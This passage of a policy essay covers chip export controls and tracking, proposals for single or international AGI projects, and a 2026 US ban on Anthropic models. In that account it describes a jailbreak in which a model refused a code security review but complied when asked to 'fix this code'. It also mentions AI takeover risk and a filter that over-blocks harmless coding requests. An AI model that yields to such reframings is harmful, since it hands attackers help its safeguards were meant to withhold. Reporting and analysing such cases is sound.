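Someone who mainly fears the US government or the leading American companies could draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures. Export licenses give the government influence over which countries can build large data centers, and a shortage of chips holds back foreign competitors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including the Chinese companies that publish most of the best open-weight models. If Moonshot and DeepSeek fell further behind, attackers would wait longer for a dangerous model they could download, but everyone else would depend more on closed American models.

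Export controls affect the balance of power inside the US much less. A president or chief executive who tried to seize power would need better AI than other Americans have, and several American companies have enough chips to compete. The case for the controls is therefore strongest while that competition lasts, because if one project absorbed all the American developers, the controls would protect a monopoly.

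Congress is close to tightening the rules. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defense bill:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips |
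| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad |

Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval the leaders needed, agreed on December 3, 2026, but the next day the final text was not yet public and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but attaching a measure to that bill does not guarantee that the measure will become law. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to have a similar chip measure removed.

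The 30-day window in the AI Overwatch Act would divide some power between the president and Congress by letting Congress stop a chip sale that the president wanted to allow. But Congress would have no comparable way to overrule a president who refused chips to a friendly country to extract a political favor.

### How can anyone tell where a chip is?

One way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives two milliseconds after the server sent its message, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther from the server, but can't make it arrive sooner. The round trip between a server in Singapore and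 a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 17 milliseconds, so the chip couldn't appear to be in Singapore.

In practice, messages take indirect routes and wait in queues, which makes the location estimate less precise. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) examines whether such methods work and what they cost. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from China, but not two warehouses in the same city.

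A smuggler could also disconnect the chip from the internet. It would then stop responding to location checks, which would be a warning sign, although chips also stop responding during repairs. A more skilled smuggler might extract the secret key and put it in a device that stays behind in Singapore. A Chinese company can also rent a chip in Malaysia without moving it, so location checks need to be paired with rules on who may rent chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department has new rules on remote access that affect Malaysia and Singapore.

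Martin also reports that on November 30 Nvidia announced it would require non-US *neoclouds*, newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use its free tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software estimates a chip's location from the delay in its messages and from *telemetry*, the data that servers send about their own operation. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken to China in two years. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start.

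The Chip Security Act would turn this voluntary effort into a legal duty, but how strict that duty would be is undecided. Legis1 reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0. The original May 2025 version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to put the main requirements in place. The committee's March 2026 version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allows a year. It also lets the department choose among methods that vary in strictness. These include cryptographic messages like the ones described above, inspections of data centers and, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), statements from the companies themselves.

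Rehman, who has no legal training, points out an obvious weakness in the bill. It calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones, so a company that knows when the inspectors are coming could move incriminating equipment out of the building first.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could meet the requirements. They never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America, but Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes Foster's account easier to believe. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says chips already transmit data on their temperature and power use,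 so adding software to check their location would be a small change.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also says that checks based on messages to the chip protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. This is plausible for the basic check, which requires only the chip's identity and the timing of its reply. The server never sees a customer's data or code, and a more private design could report only whether the chip is in a permitted country. Telemetry can reveal more, since a record of power use could show when a company was training a large model. That would help expose a secret training run but would also be valuable to a competitor. Privacy therefore depends on what the software collects and who can read it, and a requirement to "track" chips leaves both unclear.

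### Who would hold the keys?

A location check can only reveal that somebody has smuggled a chip. Engineers could also build rules into the hardware. A chip might need a digital license signed with the right secret key, and slow down or stop without a valid one. The license could expire after 90 days or allow a fixed number of operations. It could also stop the chip from linking up with thousands of others, which would permit ordinary work but prevent frontier training. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act requires much less, mainly a way to detect smuggled chips.

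Whoever controls the licenses could stop a company from training a forbidden model without its cooperation. A president could also use them to cripple a rival's company or pressure an ally. A hostile state that stole the signing key could remove every restriction from its smuggled chips.

Whether chips run or stop by default involves a tradeoff between misuse and concentration of power. If a chip needs a new license every 90 days, a smuggled chip will eventually stop working, but a government can also stop a lawful owner's chip by refusing to renew the license. If a chip instead runs until it receives a signed order to stop, its owner is safer from an abusive government, but a smuggler can avoid the order by disconnecting the chip from the network.

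No single person or institution has to hold a whole key. A method called Shamir's Secret Sharing could divide it among nine institutions so that any six could reconstruct it, while any five would learn nothing about it from their combined shares. This would prevent one official from shutting down a country's chips, provided that the institutions are independent and nobody keeps a copy of the original key.

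### One Western project

Some people want to go beyond controlling chips and combine all frontier development in a single project. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examined this idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the valuable work people can do. The US could centralize AGI development by merging existing projects or by shutting down all but the leading one. Davidson and Hadshar expected no plausible contenders outside the US and China, so their "Western" project is in effect American.

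Centralization would reduce racing between American companies, giving developers more time for security and safety tests that help prevent misuse. The benefit might be modest, because regulation could also slow a race, teams inside one project might still compete, and competition gives companies reasons to examine each other's models and advertise their own safety work. Centralization could either ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling American chips might lengthen the US lead and leave more time to pause, but China could respond by merging its own developers or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Pausing would also be politically awkward if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China.

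The US hardly needs to merge its AI projects to stay ahead in chips. But its lead in publicly available models is only about three months, so a merged project would still have a close competitor.

The strongest argument for centralization as a defense against misuse is security. A single project would have fewer systems to protect, and more money and government expertise to protect them with. But it would be a more attractive target, and the government could instead provide or require good security at several companies. Davidson and Hadshar think centralization would do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would want a single project's weights even more.

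A reader raised a good objection in a published comment on the analysis. Several projects are only as secure as the weakest one, because a thief needs to succeed only once, and more projects also mean more people who could leak information or spy. If each of three projects independently has a 5% chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 14%. A single project would then be safer unless being a more attractive target nearly tripled its risk. That could happen if a foreign government concentrated all its efforts on that project, but Davidson and Hadshar give no evidence that this would happen.

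Everyone else's access to AI would probably get worse. Companies that compete for customers have to offer them better models sooner and at lower prices, while a monopoly can keep its best models for itself. One reader thought Davidson and Hadshar had misjudged the stakes, since people could wait a few years for better AI. They replied that the wait worried them less than the power imbalance in the meantime, which could have lasting effects. Their reply is persuasive if progress is fast, because a group with much better AI than anyone else might need only a few months to make sure the others never catch up.

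The government could require the project to share its models, for example by letting many companies adapt them and compete to sell them. But companies in a competitive market share their models because they would otherwise go out of business. A monopoly wouldn't face that pressure, so it would share only as long as the rule lasted, and the people running the project would be best placed to change the rule.

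Fewer projects would also mean closer ties between AI developers and the government. The president's attention and staff are limited, so the White House can supervise one project much more closely than five. Close supervision would help if the danger came from a reckless company, but it would be dangerous if the president wanted military AI systems with a secret loyalty, because no rival developer would have both the expertise and the motive to expose them.

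Davidson and Hadshar conclude that it is very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be bad, because the risk from concentrated power outweighs the uncertain benefits. They are firmest in saying that no one should be very confident that centralizing would be good.

### How strong is the case against a single project?

The weakest part of the argument is its comparison of risks. Davidson and Hadshar concede that the spread of world-ending technology, or a takeover by AI systems themselves, could be dangerous enough to outweigh the dangers of concentrated power. They doubt it, but they had not modeled the question, and they put the chance of disaster from AI systems with the wrong goals below 10%. Someone who thinks that disaster is likely might not care much how many projects there are. One reader argued that the important question would then be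 how careful the first project to succeed is.

Another reader thought they had overlooked the main effect of centralization, that bureaucracy would slow AI progress enormously. For anyone who thinks safety research needs more time, that is a reason to centralize. Davidson replied that he didn't want a delay that made the developers less competent in general, and preferred to slow down when extra safety work would help most.

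There is little historical evidence on whether a merger would cause delay. The Manhattan Project was fast, but hardly anyone in the West was working on a bomb before it started, so it did not replace a group of competitors. The same reader blamed slow progress in nuclear fusion on a decision to spend most of the public money on a single type of reactor. Someone else answered that progress had depended on better magnets and materials, and that fusion's difficulty had more likely led to centralization than resulted from it.

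A common reply is that a single project is coming anyway, because training runs may become so expensive that only one developer can afford them, so it makes sense to design a good one early. Davidson and Hadshar answer that high costs don't necessarily lead to a monopoly. If selling AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two developers could split the revenue evenly and both profit. The government could also hire several companies as contractors, as it does for weapons.

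The quality of the project may matter more than whether there is only one. The analysis suggests ways to limit a central project's power. The project could train and test the basic models, then hand slightly older ones to private companies to adapt and sell. If there were several projects, only the largest training runs could need a central body's approval. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a project under direct US government control and gives high priority to continually assessing whether it is on track to make its AI safe. Such an assessment is useful only if someone outside the project can see it and has the power to stop the work.

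### An international project

William MacAskill, a philosopher and a colleague of Davidson and Hadshar, proposes keeping the monopoly but dividing control of it among countries. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he tentatively prefers a coalition of democracies to a US-only project, regulated private development, or a UN-run project. He argues that a coalition is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because each country would fear losing power to the others and demand safeguards, and because most leaders of democracies don't want to be dictators, even if one might.

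He models the project on Intelsat, an international satellite communications organization that the US and its allies founded in 1964. The project's nine founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would require members to get approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations and accept checks that the trained model could not do much to automate AI research. Countries that stayed out but followed the rules would get a share of the profits and access to some of the models, while countries that broke the rules would lose all trade in AI.

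Votes would depend on how much of the project each member owned:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founding members together | 15% |
| All countries that follow the rules | 10% |
| Countries and companies that invest later | 23% |

The US could therefore make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and what principles to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founding members. MacAskill accepts an American majority because he doubts the US would join otherwise.

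The protection depends on details that the draft treaty gets wrong. The draft requires two-thirds of the votes for a major decision but omits the requirement that six founding members consent. It also gives companies no votes. If shares that nobody has bought yet don't count either, the US would start with 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over the two-thirds it needs to make every decision alone. A final treaty could easily correct this, but the mistake shows how details of the voting rules can remove an apparent check on the largest member.

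In addition to voting, MacAskill proposes putting half the project's data centers outside the US and giving the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches for the data centers. If the US tried to take over the data centers after building AGI, the other founding members could shut them down. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founding members, possibly with Shamir's method, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them.

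These checks have weaknesses too. A model can't run until somebody unlocks its weights, and the government that controls the building might then be able to copy them. If each of nine governments could use the kill switch alone, one hostile or panicking leader could stop the whole project. MacAskill suspects that the US would never accept such a switch, and mentions an alternative from Lukas Finnveden in which each member owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. The US would find this easier to accept because its own chips would keep running, but that also makes it a much weaker check.

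The other countries would need a way to get the US to agree. MacAskill suggests they could offer money, talented researchers and a guaranteed supply of chips, or threaten to withhold the machines that make the chips. At the moment, the US is the one applying pressure. The MATCH Act would give its partners 150 days to bring their export controls into line with American ones, and ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains that the US wanted a satellite network partly to win support in its rivalry with the Soviet Union. But the US risked much less by sharing that network than it would by sharing advanced AI, because owning most of a satellite network couldn't help a president rule the world.

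*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a looser arrangement, in which only countries with certified regulation of frontier AI could import advanced chips. An international agency would certify each country's regulation, much as nuclear inspectors check power plants. This could limit dangerous training in many countries without restricting development to a single developer, although the proposal also favors a joint project between the US and its allies. The countries that make the chips would have the most influence over the rules, and countries without chips would have little choice but to accept them.

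An international project would spread power more widely than a national one, but less widely than the present competition between companies. MacAskill lists this concentration of power among his main worries. He has also become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote about it. Its main advantage was that a single developer could slow down during an "intelligence explosion", when AI that improves AI research might produce years of progress in months. MacAskill now thinks that an explosion driven by better software alone may be milder than he had expected, and that ordinary commercial incentives may lead companies to work out how to keep AI under control. If he is right on both points, a monopoly would bring much less benefit to justify the power it would hold.

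## Can a government's power to block dangerous models be kept to that purpose?

A government can control frontier AI without building or owning any of it, by deciding which models companies may release. Under a licensing rule, a company needs permission before each release. Under mandatory testing, officials examine each model before release and can block it if it fails.

The US had neither rule in June 2026 but forced two models off the market anyway. Their developer, Anthropic, was suing the Pentagon at the time, which makes it hard to tell whether the government was protecting the public or punishing a critic.

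### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. It believed that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude could not yet fight autonomously without unacceptable mistakes. The limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model or enforce the limits technically.

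On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had received. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, and he formally designated it a supply chain risk on March 3.

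Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on August 27. The government's entire rationale was contained in a four-page memo, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable AI models. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it a fair process.

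On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, which concerns government purchasing. That law defines a supply chain risk with verbs such as "sabotage", "manipulate" and "deny". Anthropic argued that these words describe hostile acts, such as spying by a foreign state. The majority decided that motive was irrelevant and that "deny" could mean declining to allow something. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology industry group, quotes the dissenting judge's objection that, on this reading, a contractor becomes a security risk by being willing and able to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

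Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to rehear it by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Meanwhile, the designation under the purchasing law remains in effect.

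As a customer in this dispute, the government was free to choose another supplier. But it also tried to cut Anthropic off from other customers, using powers meant for use against saboteurs. That matters when judging what happened in June.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On June 2, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order explicitly ruled out a mandatory license. Three days later, a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

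Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. The government had helped test its safeguards. A person close to the company said officials had also approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way around the safeguards of a model made by Anthropic. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in the company. The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI*. Just after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the US, including Anthropic's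 employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

The government reversed itself in stages. On June 26, Lutnick let selected US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his letter said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, but gave no details. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

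By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic admits in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government early access to future models, staff to help with testing, and a "significant" amount of computing power.

### Was the ban about safety?

White House adviser David Sacks gave the administration's explanation the day after the ban. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the administration had then acted "reluctantly". Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) adds that Sacks denied the ban had any connection with Anthropic's earlier clashes with the government.

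A source at Anthropic said that officials called at 1 p.m. on June 12, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and did not explain the threat. But an official told Axios that the talks had begun early that morning and lasted hours (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). In both accounts, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models before ordering it to restrict them, and Anthropic left them up. So the claim that talks failed is well supported, though they lasted less than a day.

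Whether the jailbreak was serious enough is a separate question. Amazon has not published its research. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, appears to be the only outside expert to have read the report, and she describes it in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to "fix this code", and after several manual steps the researchers had scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris calls this the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defenders.

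Anthropic concedes that in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to at least eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it.

Anthropic has a stake in these tests, and it chose Moussouris to review the report. But she also sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, and more than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the ban. Their support is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself because, as Moussouris notes, they hadn't read the report either. On the public evidence, the jailbreak was too minor to justify taking a product away from hundreds of millions of people. If weaker models could do the same things, blocking those uses in Fable barely hindered attackers, while defenders lost their best tool for 19 days.

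Officials may have had better reasons than the jailbreak. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan summarize. Anthropic had told officials that it was adding about 50 organizations to the 111 they had approved for Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Other reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. A source close to Anthropic said the lab cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Semafor also reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when discussing the jailbreak.

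Fear of foreign access explains more of the government's behavior than the jailbreak does. The ban covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to vetted partners. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, and American organizations were the first to get Mythos back. Amazon's report may have finally persuaded officials to take a step that some of them already wanted to take.

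The evidence that the administration wanted leverage over Anthropic is circumstantial but not trivial. It had already tried to ruin much of the company's business that year. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* points out that the ban left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which offered similar help in finding and fixing flaws. Anthropic got its models back after making promises that went well beyond fixing one jailbreak.

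Other facts make revenge a less likely motive. An administration determined to cripple Anthropic would probably not have lifted the ban after 18 days. Two weeks after imposing it, officials also asked OpenAI, which had much better relations with the White House, to limit the release of its new model. Most likely, many officials were worried about security, acted on weak stated grounds, and found that the ban gave them influence over future releases. A wish to punish Anthropic may have made them quicker to act, but the evidence doesn't establish this.

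Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had done no review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The records that might settle the matter are secret, including the evaluation, the evidence of Chinese access and the full terms on which Anthropic got its models back.

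### Permission without a license

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the ban on Fable had turned a voluntary program into what was in effect a licensing system.

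Good evidence supports this view. In July, a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next developer cooperate voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" against those that didn't follow the executive order's procedure. In June, an official had told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration.

An unofficial license can be harder to challenge than an official one. Anthropic could have asked a court to overturn Lutnick's order, but OpenAI received only a request and agreed to it, which left nothing for a judge to review.

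The standards for passing this informal review are also secret. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted in July that the government had not released its procedures, standards or definitions. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it, and The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. The public therefore can't tell what a model must do to pass, or how officials decide whom to trust with early access.

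On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a more public set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) On December 3, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Good auditors could catch both poor security and abuses by a company's leaders, but these steps do not limit what officials can demand of the companies.

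### Which legal limits would help?

The European Union has a more formal system. Its AI Act of 2024 doesn't require a license to release a general-purpose model, but the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand access to a model and evaluate it. The office can do this to check whether a company is obeying the law or to investigate a serious risk, for example after a panel of scientists raises an alarm. The Commission can then tell the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

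| Limit on officials | US directive of June 12 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None | The Act lists them and presumes a serious risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Basis in statute | A 2018 export law that may not cover access to a model | Powers that legislators wrote for AI models |
| Reasons | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence, without details | The Commission has to state its exact grounds |
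| Chance to respond | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account | At least ten working days, except in urgent cases |
| Appeal | Narrow, because export law excludes most ordinary court review | EU courts |
| Time limit | None that officials announced | None on a restriction |
| Equal treatment | An order to one company | The same duties for all developers of high-risk models |

The legal basis for the American order is doubtful. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a license for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026), the government has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export to that person's country, but Fable's users receive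 only its answers, never its weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such access as a release of the technology, because export rules have traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside their scope. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, as Anthropic itself has warned. A user sued over the order on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may not settle the question soon.

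Congress could remove this doubt by giving officials clear power to block a model. But a clear statute can still leave them too much discretion, as the Pentagon case shows. The judges in California and Washington considered the same company's refusal of the same terms, but they applied different laws. In Washington, statutory words as broad as "deny" and the judges' deference on national security were enough for the government to win. A statute should therefore specify what a model must be able to do before officials can block it.

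Those criteria should compare the model with what attackers can already get. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. If a published rule had required officials to make this comparison, they would have had to explain why Fable was more dangerous than the weaker models that passed the same test, or restrict those too. But companies shouldn't make the final decisions about such a scale, because they benefit when a jailbreak scores low.

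An appeal is much less useful if it takes longer than the ban. Anthropic won its first ruling against the Pentagon on March 26 (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026), 27 days after Trump's announcement. The ban on Fable lasted only 18 days. A company facing such a ban may give officials what they want rather than wait for a judge, especially if it is preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was.

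Ten working days to respond would also be too long if criminals were already using a jailbreak to attack hospitals. The EU therefore allows faster action in urgent cases, but an official who wants to punish a company can claim that its case is urgent. A better compromise would be to let officials block a model immediately for, say, 14 days. The order would then lapse unless a judge had seen the evidence and extended it. The judge could examine classified material in private. In June, the deadline alone would have shortened the ban by only four days. It would have mattered more that officials knew from the start they would need to convince someone outside the administration.

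The EU's rules also have weaknesses. The Commission's power to fine AI developers took effect only in August 2026, so there is hardly any record of how it uses that power. The Commission both investigates companies and decides whether to penalize them. The AI Act exempts AI systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it would not settle a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

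The EU can also do less than the US about misuse. It can remove an American model from the European market, but a criminal in Brazil could still use it. The US can shut the model down worldwide, which makes its power more useful in a real emergency and more dangerous if officials abuse it. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded to the ban by warning against overreliance on certain models. The EU had gained access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days.

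### Should testing be mandatory?

The best argument for mandatory testing is that a company earns money by releasing a model early, while the hospitals and banks that attackers hit suffer most of the harm from a mistake. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which calls the ban on Fable arbitrary, still argues that private companies should not decide what risks society has to accept. Voluntary testing is least likely to reach the company that most needs it, since a reckless developer can decline. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, has suggested that the government review AI models as it reviews new drugs, which companies have to prove safe before selling them.

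A legal duty to test models and report the results could also give society more warning. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, point out that defenses against biological attacks take a long time to build, so officials need to hear early about a model that could help with one. After June, a developer that discovers such an ability might hesitate to report it because the government could ban the model. If every developer had to run the same tests and report the results, companies could no longer choose whether to disclose a danger.

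Even someone who distrusts the government might also see a reason to support a licensing law. The US has already shown that it can remove a model from the market without one, and if Congress doesn't pass one, officials will keep that power without having to publish criteria or explain themselves. Anthropic took a similar position on the night of the ban, writing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

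One objection is that testing would protect the largest companies from competition. If the required tests cost a hypothetical $5 million, they would equal 1% of the budget for a model that costs $500 million to train, but half the budget for one that costs $10 million. Large companies can also lend the government staff and computing power, as Anthropic has promised to do, and may help write the tests that their rivals have to pass.

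A high threshold would solve much of the cost problem, because most small developers don't train frontier models. But it would not stop companies from using the process against each other. Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon called officials about Fable in the hours before the ban. They may all have been sincere, but a competitor could gain a lot from such a call. Officials should have to confirm a reported flaw with their own tests before blocking a model.

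The danger that officials will abuse the power is harder to remove. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes a hypothetical administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election. A president could also hold up a model until its developer changed how it answers political questions, or approve a rival in which the president's family had invested. Published criteria would make the most blatant abuses easier to spot, but a hostile official could still order another test, and a company can lose its lead during a three-month delay.

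Licensing may also achieve little against hackers, since open-weight models soon catch up with a blocked model and defenders can't use it in the meantime. This argument is weaker for biology, where even a short delay could matter and most users would hardly miss the blocked abilities.

On balance, the case for mandatory testing of a few dangerous abilities is strong, but the case for a general license is weak. Under a licensing law, officials can stop a release just by not responding. A testing law could instead let a company release its model after, for example, 30 days unless officials had documented a specific danger. This would sometimes let a dangerous model through because the testers were too slow or too few, so the rule would be safe only if the government paid for enough of them. But a president who wanted to stop a rival's model would have to produce evidence that it was dangerous.

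## Can stronger public defenses replace limits on access?

Testing before release, like the other measures discussed so far, works by controlling who can build, release or use an AI model. Resilience is a society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from attacks, whatever AI the attackers have. A country with enough resilience would have less reason to let anyone control access to AI models.

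### The case for lasting restriction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that stronger defenses can fully replace limits on access. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They think a technology should spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but that governments should restrict it if it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe.

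They put AI for biological attacks and for attacks on critical infrastructure in the second group. A cure takes longer to develop than a pathogen, and the disease spreads in the meantime. Infrastructure operators have to fix every flaw because an attacker needs only one, but power and water systems often run on software that nobody has updated for years or even decades. Sometimes this is because the operator can't switch the system off, the company that wrote the software has closed, or other old equipment depends on it.

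Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states, much as governments guard enriched uranium. The first part of their plan, compute security, would require sellers of advanced chips to have a license naming each recipient. Owners would have to report resales and moves, and inspectors would check that the chips were still there. Broken chips would also need verified disposal.

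The second part is information security, which protects model weights and research from terrorists and from employees who might leak them on principle. It includes an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist. It doesn't aim to keep out China, because doing so could take years and drive away the many Chinese researchers at American AI companies. The third part is safeguards on the models themselves, such as refusals, filters, identity checks and government tests.

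Hendrycks and colleagues oppose concentrating AI development in a single national project, and they would rather make developers partly liable for catastrophic misuse than require licenses. But their plan sets no end date for its restrictions, and Toner objects mainly to restrictions that last.

### Using restriction to buy time

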